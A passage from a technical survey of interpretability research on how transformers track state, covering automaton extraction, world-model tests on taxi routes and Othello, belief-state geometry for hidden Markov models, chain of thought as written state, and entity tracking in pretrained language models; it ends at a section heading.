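*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) avoids this problem by restricting the transformer's design so that researchers can convert the trained network into readable Python code. In the code for a task that involved ranking symbols by frequency, they could see how correct counts could still lead to wrong answers. The method works only for networks built and trained this way. L*, by contrast, needs only answers to its queries, and *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) applies a version of it to robot control.

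### Directions for states and the limits of attention

Adriaensen and Maene also looked for the states in the networks' final vectors. Layer normalisation gives all these vectors the same length, so only their direction can affect the output. They generated many endings of up to 100 symbols that returned the extracted machine to the same state, and measured how closely the resulting vectors lined up. For "starts with 1" and the two-cell gridworld, the average cosine similarity to the mean direction was above 0.999 (1 means the same direction). For "only 1s" it was 0.96 for one state and 0.99 for the other.

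Knowing the machine helped Adriaensen and Maene find inputs on which the networks fail. In the language "only 1s", a single 0 rules out the string, however many 1s follow. The network detects a 0 by attending strongly to it, but a long sequence dilutes its attention to any one symbol, as with the flip-flop. Michael Hahn proved that changing one of n input symbols changes the final vector of a soft-attention transformer by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. A long enough run of 1s should therefore make the network miss an earlier 0. In their test on a 0 followed by 99 1s, the network went wrong from position 54 onwards. For "starts with 1", the network stopped accounting for an initial 0 at position 132.

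The network for "only 1s" had nevertheless scored 100% on random sequences of 1,000 symbols. About half the symbols in such sequences are 0s, so the test almost never includes a single 0 followed by a long run of 1s.

The failure in the three-cell gridworld has a different cause. Two moves in the same direction always bring the walker to a wall, and the network had heads that attended to the current move and the two before it. The network failed on sequences that only alternate left and right, which never repeat a move, so it probably relied on recent moves instead of working out the position from the running sum.

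### Machines without an error state

Many of these languages have a *garbage state*, which the machine enters once the string can no longer become valid. With brackets one deep, for example, it enters this state after a second opening bracket in a row. In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained networks only on valid strings, as some earlier researchers had done. Here are the results at the end of test sequences of 100 symbols:

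| Language or machine | Network's accuracy on the intended task | Extracted machine's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 0% | 100% |
| Starts with 1 | 42% | 100% |
| Brackets, one deep | 0% | 100% |
| Brackets, up to two deep | 0% | 62% |
| Two-cell gridworld | 100% | 100% |
| Three-cell gridworld | 99% | 99% |

A valid string never passes through the garbage state, so the networks had no examples of it. In the first three rows, the extraction found a small machine that fit the network almost perfectly but had no garbage state. Symbols that should have led there usually left the machine in the same state. For brackets one deep, an extra opening bracket leaves the depth at one and an extra closing bracket leaves it at zero, so the network had learned a gridworld with two cells.

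A common scoring method, *character prediction*, would not have revealed this. After each symbol, the network predicts which symbols may come next, and it rejects the string at the first symbol it had ruled out. Its later predictions don't affect the score. A gridworld with the right list of allowed symbols for each cell therefore gets a perfect score on brackets. It has learned to accept or reject whole strings correctly, but it hasn't learned that a mistake is permanent, which matters if someone asks for the state after an invalid symbol.

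### Testing a machine that is too large to extract

L* is impractical for machines with millions of states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether a model agrees with a known machine on samples of the machine's states.

They first show why checking the next symbol isn't enough. Suppose players drop disks into seven columns that hold 1,000 disks each, until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but its next move is legal more than 99% of the time. Now take two boards that are identical except that the first column has room for two more disks on one and three more on the other. The same next moves are legal on both, so no test of the next move can distinguish them. A test has to look three moves ahead, because dropping three more disks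 into that column is legal only on the second board.

Vafa and colleagues call the shortest continuations that are valid from one state but not from the other the *Myhill–Nerode boundary* of the two states. They use it to define two tests:

- The *compression test* takes two different histories that lead to the same state. The model passes if it allows the same continuations after both.
- The *distinction test* takes histories that lead to different states. *Recall* is the share of the true boundary that the model also treats as valid after one history but not the other. *Precision* is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

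A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every symbol in the continuation a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. The tests use only the model's outputs, unlike some similarly named measures of neuron overlap in chain-of-thought research. Both tests are necessary because the model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 passes the compression test perfectly, since it treats all boards alike, but has zero recall on the distinction test.

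Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" or "north". The map has 4,580 intersections, and the state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random walks:

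| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Routes with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, as no model was perfect. At least 96% of the complete routes the models generated between new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of those from the first model were the shortest possible. The models have learned the map by the usual measures, but even the random-walk model failed the compression test half the time. That model scored 100% when the test used continuations of only one turn, so the inconsistencies appear only further along the route.

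The low scores may understate what the models learned, for two reasons. First, a model fails a compression comparison if any of 30 sampled continuations contains a turn that falls below the threshold, which is a strict standard for long routes. Second, a model trained on shortest routes is likely to give legal but inefficient turns a low probability, which lowers its recall even if it has learned the streets. The second reason doesn't apply to the random-walk model.

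The inconsistencies also have practical effects. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

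The researchers also tried to reconstruct a map from each model's routes, adding a new street only when a route made no sense without one. The random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the true one.

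The contrast was even clearer in Othello, where a model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 and 1.00. Both did well on the older tests. With a 10% chance of a forced random move, the championship model completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the other. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so their games probably show much less of the rules.

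Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to large language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues the same way for both sets in only 21% of cases.

### States that an observer can only estimate

In all these machines, the inputs determine the state exactly. A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) instead moves between its states at random and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols, and can at best assign a probability to each state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call this set of probabilities the *belief state* in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

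Their simplest example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three states, depending on which of these comes next. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each state a probability of one third. If the first symbol is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so there is now a two-thirds chance that a random bit comes next. The same reasoning gives:

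| Symbols seen | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random bit next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In general, if η is the row of current probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief after seeing x is

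η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

This is a state machine too, with beliefs as its states. Some beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but not for later ones. For example, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both "1, 0" and "0, 1". The symbol after that is certain to be 0 if the sequence began "0, 1", but has only a one in four chance of being 0 if it began "1, 0".

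Shai and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers to predict the next symbol of a hidden Markov model called Mess3. Mess3 has three states and three symbols. Each state emits one symbol more often than the others, and the machine stays in its current state 90% of the time. Every belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The possible beliefs form a fractal in this triangle, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

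The researchers then fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities, and its predictions reproduced the fractal. The pattern became sharper during training and remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. The network's longest input was ten symbols, which allows only 59,049 sequences, so its training data probably included most of the common ones many times. The experiment therefore doesn't show how accurate the beliefs are on unfamiliar sequences.

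In a second HMM, every third symbol shows whether the two random bits before it differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. No single layer's vectors contained the full pattern, but the vectors from all layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than those between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later symbols. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these representations or updates them by the formula above.

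As with other probes, it isn't always clear how much of the result comes from training. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* trained two-layer transformers on a four-state HMM and found that probes could read beliefs from untrained networks about as well. It also tried to recover the machine itself, by sorting the vectors into four clusters and counting how often the network moved from one to another. The error in the recovered transition probabilities (0 is perfect) depended on how clearly the symbols revealed the state:

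| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

Training made a reliable difference only in the middle case. In the last case the method failed completely, even though the trained networks predicted almost as well as possible. So a network can predict that well without having a few distinct clusters that correspond to the machine's states.

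### How attention adds up the evidence

The formula for updating beliefs computes each belief from the previous one, which a one-layer transformer can't do. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that one-layer networks trained on versions of Mess3 treat each symbol as separate evidence. In the triangle of beliefs, attention adds an arrow for every earlier symbol, pointing towards the corner that symbol favours. The arrows are shorter for symbols further back, because older symbols give little information about the current state.

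The theory predicts how fast a symbol's influence fades. If the HMM moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the influence of a symbol n steps back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x = 0.15, the influence falls to 55% after one step, 30% after two and 17% after three. The trained network's attention weights closely followed this curve.

Adding a separate vector for each symbol is only an approximation, because a symbol's correct effect depends on the evidence already provided by the others. After attention, the vectors formed a fractal that matched the one predicted for separate evidence and differed from that of the true beliefs. The MLP then reshaped it into approximately the true one, though how it does this is still unclear. The separate-evidence prediction fits closely when each state emits its own symbol 20% to 60% of the time, and gradually less well outside that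 range.

The theory also predicts that a network needs more than one head when x is greater than 1/3. In that case 1 − 3x is negative, so a symbol counts for a state at one distance and against it at the next. One head can't reproduce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head learned an incomplete pattern and predicted worse, while networks with two heads used the heads to push in opposite directions. The account is more convincing than a match between pictures alone because it predicts when a network of a certain design will fail.

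Deeper networks can get very close to the exact answer. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on HMMs. Within the training length of 20 steps, the uncertainty of the model's predictions differed from the correct value by less than 0.0001 bits on average.

Large language models also seem to form such beliefs about machines that appear only in their input. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from each of 40 HMMs, 30 of which they had designed for the study. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From position 15,000 onwards, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM. When the researchers replaced the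 part of the vectors that the probes had identified, predictions stayed about as good if the new values represented the correct belief, and became much worse if they represented an unrelated one. However, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted only about as well as a method that looks at just the last three to five letters.

A belief needs one number per state, so beliefs about realistic machines would soon become too large for the residual stream. One solution is to keep a separate belief for each part of the machine. Two independent machines with 100 states each have 10,000 joint states, but two separate beliefs need only 200 numbers. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that a belief can be split this way without losing information even for some machines that influence each other, and finds separate beliefs in transformers trained on their combined output.

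### What counts as the same state

The number of states a machine has depends on which differences between histories one counts. Mess3 has three states as a generator. But it can emit its symbols in any order, so all histories allow the same continuations, and its language has only one state by the Myhill–Nerode definition. Vafa and colleagues' 1% threshold would not change this, since even the least likely next symbol has a probability of at least 11% in the version that Shai and colleagues used. An optimal predictor of Mess3 has infinitely many states, one for each belief.

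The machine L* finds depends on the outputs it is given. Given only a network's most likely next symbol, it may find a small machine for Mess3. With exact probabilities, it would have to keep adding states, because it treats a tiny difference in probability the same as a large one. Beliefs are points in a space, and *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that histories with nearby beliefs must lead to similar predictions. A finite machine can therefore still be a good approximation.

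Internal vectors can also differ when the beliefs are the same. A 2026 follow-up to Shai and colleagues' work added a "coin" to the HMM. The coin's outcome affected later symbols for a while and then became irrelevant. Small transformers kept the outcome in the residual stream long after it had stopped mattering. Removing it at that point didn't change the predictions, but removing it earlier made them much worse. Narrowing the residual stream alone didn't make the networks drop the outcome, perhaps because attention can read it again from the input. With many coins, the narrower networks lost the oldest outcomes first.

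Grouping a network's vectors can therefore split one state in two because of a coin that no longer matters. The taxi models show the opposite problem. A probe could read the same intersection from different histories, even though the model allowed different routes after them.

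## Writing the state down: chain of thought

Chain of thought gets around a transformer's limited depth. As *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains, the model turns the result of one pass into a token, which becomes part of its input on the next pass.

For a finite automaton, the chain-of-thought tokens can be the states. For parity, the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 produces the states 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The network receives the five inputs and an end marker, then writes one state at a time. To write the fourth state, it needs only the third state (0), which is already in the text, and the fourth input (1). The fourth state is δ(0, 1) = 1. Every step has this form, so a sequence of 1,000 inputs needs no more layers than a sequence of five. The network only has to learn the transition table, which has four entries for parity and 3,600 for a machine with 60 states and 60 inputs.

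Writing out the states makes the network slower to answer, but training is still fast because the training text already contains the correct states, so the network can process all the steps at once.

### Finding the right input

The network still has to find the fourth input when it writes the fourth state. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, describe a two-layer circuit that does this for sequences of any length:

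1. A head in the first layer attends to the end-of-input marker and copies its position.
2. The first MLP subtracts this from the current position and adds one, which gives the number of the next step.
3. A head in the second layer attends to the input with that number.
4. The second MLP applies the transition rule to this input and the last written state.

In the parity example, the marker is at position 6 and the third state is at position 9. Since 9 − 6 + 1 = 4, the network fetches the fourth input. The third state is the token at its current position, so the network doesn't have to fetch it.

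Cabannes and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on sequences of up to 32 inputs. The tasks were copying the input, parity, and a rule that multiplies the state by the input and adds 1, modulo 11. For copying and parity, the attention patterns closely matched the circuit and hardly changed with the values of the inputs. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers removed all attention outside the circuit, but fell to nearly chance when they removed the link to either the marker or the next input.

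They also took a network that had learned to copy and retrained only its second MLP on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. This is good evidence that the attention layers fetch the needed information regardless of the state machine, and that the second MLP contains the rule. Networks that first trained on the multiplication task for 200 passes needed fewer than 30 more to learn parity, compared with about 1,000 from scratch.

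Some networks used other methods. In narrow networks, the second head sometimes attended only to every other input, probably after the first layer had combined neighbouring inputs. A one-layer network also learned to write correct parity states, although the circuit needs two layers. It could do this by counting the 1s again at every step and ignoring the states it had written.

### Making the network use what it writes

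Liu and colleagues faced the same problem when they tried to fix their parity networks, which failed on unusual counts. They alternated inputs and states in the text, which put the latest state beside the next input. But a network could still count instead of using the states, so they added a *recency bias*, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

With both written states and a recency bias, networks trained on sequences of 40 inputs stayed accurate when the proportion of 1s changed and on sequences of up to 128 inputs. Writing the states without the recency bias did not improve accuracy on longer sequences. The bias would probably not help without the written states either, because parity depends on every input equally.

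Other early results suggest that finding the right part of the text is the difficult step. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) found that models fine-tuned to write out their steps still failed on longer inputs. They made mistakes even on kinds of steps they had seen in training, probably because their attention wasn't finding the relevant tokens. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) used written steps designed to be easy for a transformer to produce. All its models trained on parity up to length 40 were perfect at length 50, though this is a much smaller extension than from 40 to 128.

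### A machine with 60 states

Zhang, Du and colleagues (*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, 2025) looked for a state machine inside larger networks that write their states. They used three groups with 60 members each: addition modulo 60, the even shuffles of five objects (A5), and A4 combined with a counter modulo 5. Only A5 is non-solvable, but all three have a transition table with 3,600 entries. Transformers that wrote their states were nearly perfect on all three groups, while variants that used looped layers or meaningless pause tokens instead failed on longer sequences.

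In another test, the researchers divided each group's inputs into subsets and trained on sequences that each used only one subset. The transformer still had perfect accuracy on sequences that mixed subsets. These sequences contain no new transitions, so a network that reads the last written state has nothing more to learn, but one that relied on the inputs alone would face unfamiliar combinations. An LSTM failed this test, even though it also processes one input at a time. Zhang and colleagues suspect it failed because its input didn't include the states.

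They then used activation patching on A5, replacing one component's output with its output from a prompt with a different next state. If q is the original answer, q′ the other prompt's answer, and P and P\* the probabilities before and after the patch, the effect is

½ [(P\*(q′) − P(q′)) / P(q′) + (P(q) − P\*(q)) / P\*(q)].

An accurate network gives q′ almost no probability before the patch, which can make the first fraction very large. So the scores are better for ranking components than for measuring how much each contributes.

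The first MLP mattered at the current input's position, and the late MLPs at the last position, where the network predicts the next state. No single attention head had much effect. But when the researchers blocked the last position's attention to the current input, probes there could no longer identify that input. Attention is therefore necessary, though it may be spread across several heads.

Zhang and colleagues measured what each late MLP contributes by applying the network's final linear map to its intermediate vectors, a method called the *logit lens*. The last of the 12 MLPs supplied 72% of the increase in the correct state's logit (its score before the softmax).

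### Neurons and states

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Zhang and colleagues tried to assign each neuron to one of the 60 states. For every pair of previous state and input, they multiplied the neuron's activation by the amount its output vector adds to the correct next state's logit. They then took the 60 pairs with the highest products and compared them with the 60 pairs that lead to each state.

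A neuron counted as belonging to a state if at least 12 of the 60 pairs matched, while a random choice would match one on average. By this standard, 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer belonged to a state, as did 79.6% in the second-to-last layer and 38.7% in the third-to-last. All 60 pairs matched for about 15.5% of last-layer neurons.

The researchers also compared the sets of active neurons, N and N′, on two prompts:

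- *Compression*, for prompts that lead to the same state, is |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|.
- *Distinction*, for prompts that lead to different states, is 1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|.

For example, if two prompts each activate 100 neurons and share 90 of them, compression is 90/110, or about 0.82. Both measures averaged close to 1 at every step, and did the same for the other two groups and in a larger version of GPT-2. Vafa and colleagues use the same names for tests that don't measure neuron activity.

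Of the most active last-layer neurons at a given step, 79.7% belonged to the correct state, but these made up only 25.3% of the neurons assigned to that state. Zhang and colleagues infer that the same state activates different neurons at different steps, which would be odd for an automaton, since its states don't depend on the step number. But the two percentages also imply that the number of neurons they counted as active was only about a third of the number they had assigned to a typical state. The second percentage therefore couldn't have been much higher than a third, and may be weak evidence of differences between steps.

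### Skipped steps, false states and longer sequences

Real text often leaves out steps, so Zhang and colleagues trained a network on examples that randomly omitted states other than the last. At the position where the network predicts the next state, they could then use probes to read that state and the two after it. Later states appeared in later layers. When the researchers suppressed the first state, the second became almost unreadable, so the network seems to apply the rule several times in successive layers. This is the sequential algorithm that Li and colleagues did not find in their permutation networks, although here it covers only about three steps.

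The next test put false states into the text. Accuracy fell to 0.017 when the most recent state was false, but barely changed when the false state was further back. This suggests that the network relies on the last written state. A network that correctly applied the rule to a false state would always give a wrong answer, because in a group, the same input never takes two different states to the same next state. But guessing among 60 states would also give about 0.017 accuracy. Counting how often the network gives the state that follows from the false one would be more informative.

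Training on examples with a false last state raised accuracy to 0.896. In this network, probes could read the true previous state until the last MLP, even though the text contained a false one. When the researchers blocked the final layer's attention to the position before the false state, where the network had predicted the true one, the probe's accuracy for the correct next state fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero. The same block made little difference in a network trained without false states. So the retrained network seems to recover the state from its own earlier internal vectors when the text is wrong.

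Longer sequences were a problem. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on up to 20 inputs, without position encodings because this usually helps with new lengths, and measured how often the whole sequence of states was correct:

| Inputs | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written states | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.868 | 0.527 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0 |
| LSTM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

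The transition rule is the same at step 23 as at step 3, so the network has already learned it. The network is more likely to fail at finding the 23rd input.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a format in which each instruction names the variables it connects, as in "b = g(a)". This makes the task easier because the network can find the next instruction by name instead of by position. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to track states in this format by ordinary gradient descent, including for non-solvable groups.

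How much longer than the training sequences a network can go depends on the machine. In a counter modulo 6, only one input leads from a given state to another, and networks trained on short sequences also solved much longer ones. But if the inputs shuffle five cups and the state is the position of a ball, many shuffles move the ball from cup 2 to cup 4. Networks trained on this task could handle only sequences a constant factor longer than those in training. According to the proof, attention concentrates sharply on the relevant text in the first case, but in the second some of it goes to irrelevant instructions. The researchers extended the range by having the network write solutions for sequences twice as long, training it on these, and repeating the process.

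In Zhang and colleagues' A5 task, the states are the 60 members of the group, so only one input leads from any state to any other. By this theory, the task should be the easier kind. The early failure may come from having to find inputs without names, though neither study compares the two formats.

### Is the automaton inside the model?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their network contains an implicit finite automaton. There is good evidence that the network has learned the transition rule, but in the standard set-up the text carries the state. The network reads the last state, computes one transition and writes the result, without storing anything itself. ELIZA's replies served similarly as a memory. It would be more accurate to say that the network and the text together form an automaton.

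The neuron results don't settle the matter, because the last layers are close to the output. A neuron whose output vector favours state 7 is most useful if it is active when the answer is 7, so we should expect such neurons to group by answer in any accurate classifier. A network trained to name 60 kinds of flower would probably also score well on compression and distinction. The drop from 90.0% to 38.7% over three layers fits this explanation.

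The method of assigning neurons to states makes the problem worse, because it includes each neuron's effect on the correct answer. Suppose a neuron is equally active on all 3,600 pairs and its output vector favours state 7. Its 60 highest products then come from the 60 pairs that lead to state 7, so it would count as a perfect match even though its activity contains no information about the state. A random choice of pairs is therefore too weak a baseline. A better one would shuffle each neuron's activations among the pairs and repeat the assignment. Compression and distinction avoid this problem, since they depend only on which neurons are active.

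To show that the network itself carries the state, an experiment would have to separate the state from the text. The network trained on false states is the best one to test. One could leave its text unchanged, replace the internal vectors at the previous position with those from a run with a different true state, and check whether the next answer follows from the new state. If later answers also continued from that state while the text remained false, the network would be maintaining its own state. The existing test covers only one step and shows where the information comes from, but not whether the network updates it by the rule.

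### Replacing the text with internal vectors

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) did this kind of swap on networks that can answer without writing their intermediate states. The networks learn to answer either after writing every state as text or after producing six internal vectors, each fed back as input. Training also pushes the network's internal vectors just before the answer to be similar in both cases.

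The rule was again to multiply the state by the input and add 1, this time usually modulo 50. Liang and Pan paired questions that had the same last input but different intermediate states, and copied a vector from one run into the other. Copying the vector at the marker that begins the internal steps changed the answer to the other question's answer in 90.1% of cases, while copying the fifth vector did so in only 0.5%. The network therefore uses an internal intermediate state, at least early in the process.

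This result was for two transitions. With three, both intermediate states were readable, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two were readable. Even with 31 transitions and up to 20 internal vectors, the networks didn't go through the whole chain.

They could still answer many of the longer questions because some inputs make the past less important. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, leaves only five possible results, so many different earlier states become the same. If the modulus is prime, no input does this. Accuracy on sequences of up to 32 tokens reflects the difference:

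| Modulus | Inputs that merge states | States written as text | Internal vectors | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 49 | 6 of 48 | 100% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 29 of 49 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 48 | 31 of 47 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |

Accuracy depends on more than the number of inputs that merge states. Modulo 46, about half of the inputs do so, nearly all of them merging states only in pairs, and accuracy with internal vectors was 16.7%. Written states were usually far more reliable, though they also failed in one case, modulo 43, where accuracy was 28.7%.

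Liang and Pan found the same pattern with randomly chosen transition functions in place of arithmetic. When every function was reversible, the readable intermediate states disappeared on long sequences. By this account, tracking shuffled objects should be especially hard for such networks, because a shuffle never merges two arrangements, while tracking position in a gridworld should be easier, because walls merge positions.

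### Removing the written steps during training

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, lists as an open question whether networks trained on written steps learn to carry out those steps internally or replace them with statistical shortcuts. Liang and Pan's results suggest that the answer depends on the length of the task and on how much of the past matters.

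Tsilivis and colleagues gradually removed the written states from the training text and found that even one-layer networks could sometimes learn to give the final state directly. Networks trained only on final answers from the start failed, so the written states helped the networks find a solution that they could then use without writing the states. Gradual removal was not essential. When the researchers mixed examples with different numbers of written states and specified the length of the answer, a single network could learn both to write every state and to answer directly.

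Their networks had the most difficulty with prime counters. Liang and Pan's explanation doesn't apply there, because a counter adds its inputs, and addition never merges states, whether or not the modulus is prime.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a deeper network can learn to do the written steps internally, layer by layer. Their task is to find the parity of a hidden selection of the input bits. With eight selected bits, the full chain of thought has three levels: the parities of four pairs, then of two groups of four, then of all eight. Training removes a whole level at a time, so it takes three stages instead of the seven needed to remove one step at a time. By the end, each layer computes one level.

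This doesn't necessarily contradict Tsilivis and colleagues' finding that width helps more than depth. The proof uses a specially designed network, with one layer per level and a mask that lets each level read only from lower ones. It shows that layers can replace the steps under these conditions, not that an ordinary transformer would use its layers this way. The number of layers also grows only logarithmically with the number of selected bits, so the construction is a shortcut, much like an associative scan.

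## Pretrained language models that follow changing objects

Most of the networks discussed so far learned a single state machine from data made for that purpose. Language models trained on ordinary text also have to track objects that change. They might match the small networks in what they can track, the mistakes they make, or the mechanism they use, but matching in one doesn't imply matching in the others.

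### Objects in boxes

The most detailed study of the mechanism is *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, which Tang, Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026. They adapted a task that Kim and Schuster had introduced in 2023. A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists up to 12 operations, each of which puts an object in a box, removes one or moves one. The model has to complete a sentence about one of the boxes. Here is a shorter prompt of the same kind:

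> The coin is in Box 0, the lamp is in Box 1, the glove and the spoon are in Box 2. Put the map into Box 1. Remove the spoon from Box 2. Move the coin in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The correct answer is the lamp, the map and the coin, in any order:

| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the description | coin | lamp | glove, spoon |
| "Put the map ..." | coin | lamp, map | glove, spoon |
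| "Remove the spoon ..." | coin | lamp, map | glove |
| "Move the coin ..." | empty | lamp, map, coin | glove |

A finite automaton could do this with one state for each arrangement of the objects. If a box can hold any number of objects, eight objects and seven boxes already allow about 17 million arrangements, because each object can be in any of the boxes or in none.

However, order matters less here than it does for shuffled objects. Every operation specifies an object and its new location, so the coin's location depends only on the last operation that mentions the coin. Each object's location is therefore a resettable memory, like the flip-flop. A network that finds the latest mention of each object doesn't need to work out the intermediate arrangements.

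The researchers studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B without training them on the task. They counted an answer as correct only if it listed exactly the right objects. With two solved examples in its prompt, Llama-3.1-70B was right 91.3% of the time when one operation affected the box in question, and 57.3% of the time when seven did. CodeLlama-13B, which most of the results on mechanism come from, did much worse. Without examples, it got only 12.6% of full answers right after one such operation, even when empty boxes were excluded from the count. The first object it named was right far more often, 91% of the time after a single "put" and 84% after a single "remove". The experiments on mechanism mostly explain how the model gets this first object.

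### Gathering the answer at the last token

If a model updated a complete record of the boxes' contents as it read, some internal vector should encode where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's residual stream at the final word "the". One set of probes predicted which box, if any, held each of 100 objects. For objects that the text mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. A second set predicted only whether each object was in the box the question was about, and was close to 90% accurate.

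The second figure overstates how well the probes work, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes and a probe that always answered "no" would also score well. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their positive answers were right, which are fairer measures of their performance. The researchers also placed probes at the box number in each operation, to test whether the model had already worked out that box's contents there. Accuracy was almost the same, at 88%, but these probes found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their positive answers were right. The contents of a box therefore become much easier to read once the model has reached the question.

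Probes for earlier arrangements did best in about the same layers as probes for the final one. If the model went through the operations one by one in successive layers at the last token, earlier arrangements should have been most readable in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model instead collects the relevant information from the whole text in parallel. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-70B.

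This differs from the fine-tuned permutation models, where the readable state extended further along the sequence with each layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because their operations name the objects. A swap of positions 2 and 3 moves different objects depending on what came before, so a model can't track the objects just by looking up names. The probes don't rule out that the model represents the full state across many tokens or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

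### Putting an object in a box

In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues had traced how language models answer such questions when nothing changes. They found four groups of attention heads that work in sequence. For "the lamp is in Box 1" followed by "Box 1 contains the", the steps are:

1. At the first mention of Box 1, heads collect information about the phrase, including the lamp's place in the list.
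2. At "Box 1" in the question, heads attend to the first mention and copy this information.
3. At the last token, heads fetch it from the question's "Box 1".
4. Later heads at the last token use it to attend to "lamp" and copy the word.

The heads in the middle steps pass on a position, such as "second in the list", and not the word itself. This explains why, when researchers patch the vector at the last token with one from a prompt that lists the objects in a different order, the model looks up the position given by the patched vector in its own prompt and names the object there.

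Tang and colleagues tested whether the circuit that names objects in the description also names objects added by an instruction such as "Put the map into Box 1". They patched one attention head at a time and selected those that mattered most for naming the right object. In CodeLlama-13B, they selected 106 heads for objects in the description and 118 for added objects. The two circuits use the same method, though some of their heads differ. The heads for the last two steps overlapped considerably, but those for the first two hardly did. Even so, the first-step heads did much the same job in both circuits, since exchanging them between the circuits hurt performance less than exchanging any other group. Both circuits also represented positions in the same part of the residual stream.

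The two circuits share a method but don't combine their results well. In prompts with one "put", CodeLlama-13B usually listed either the objects from the description or the added ones, but rarely both. Only about 19% of its full answers were correct.

### A removal tag that ignores the box

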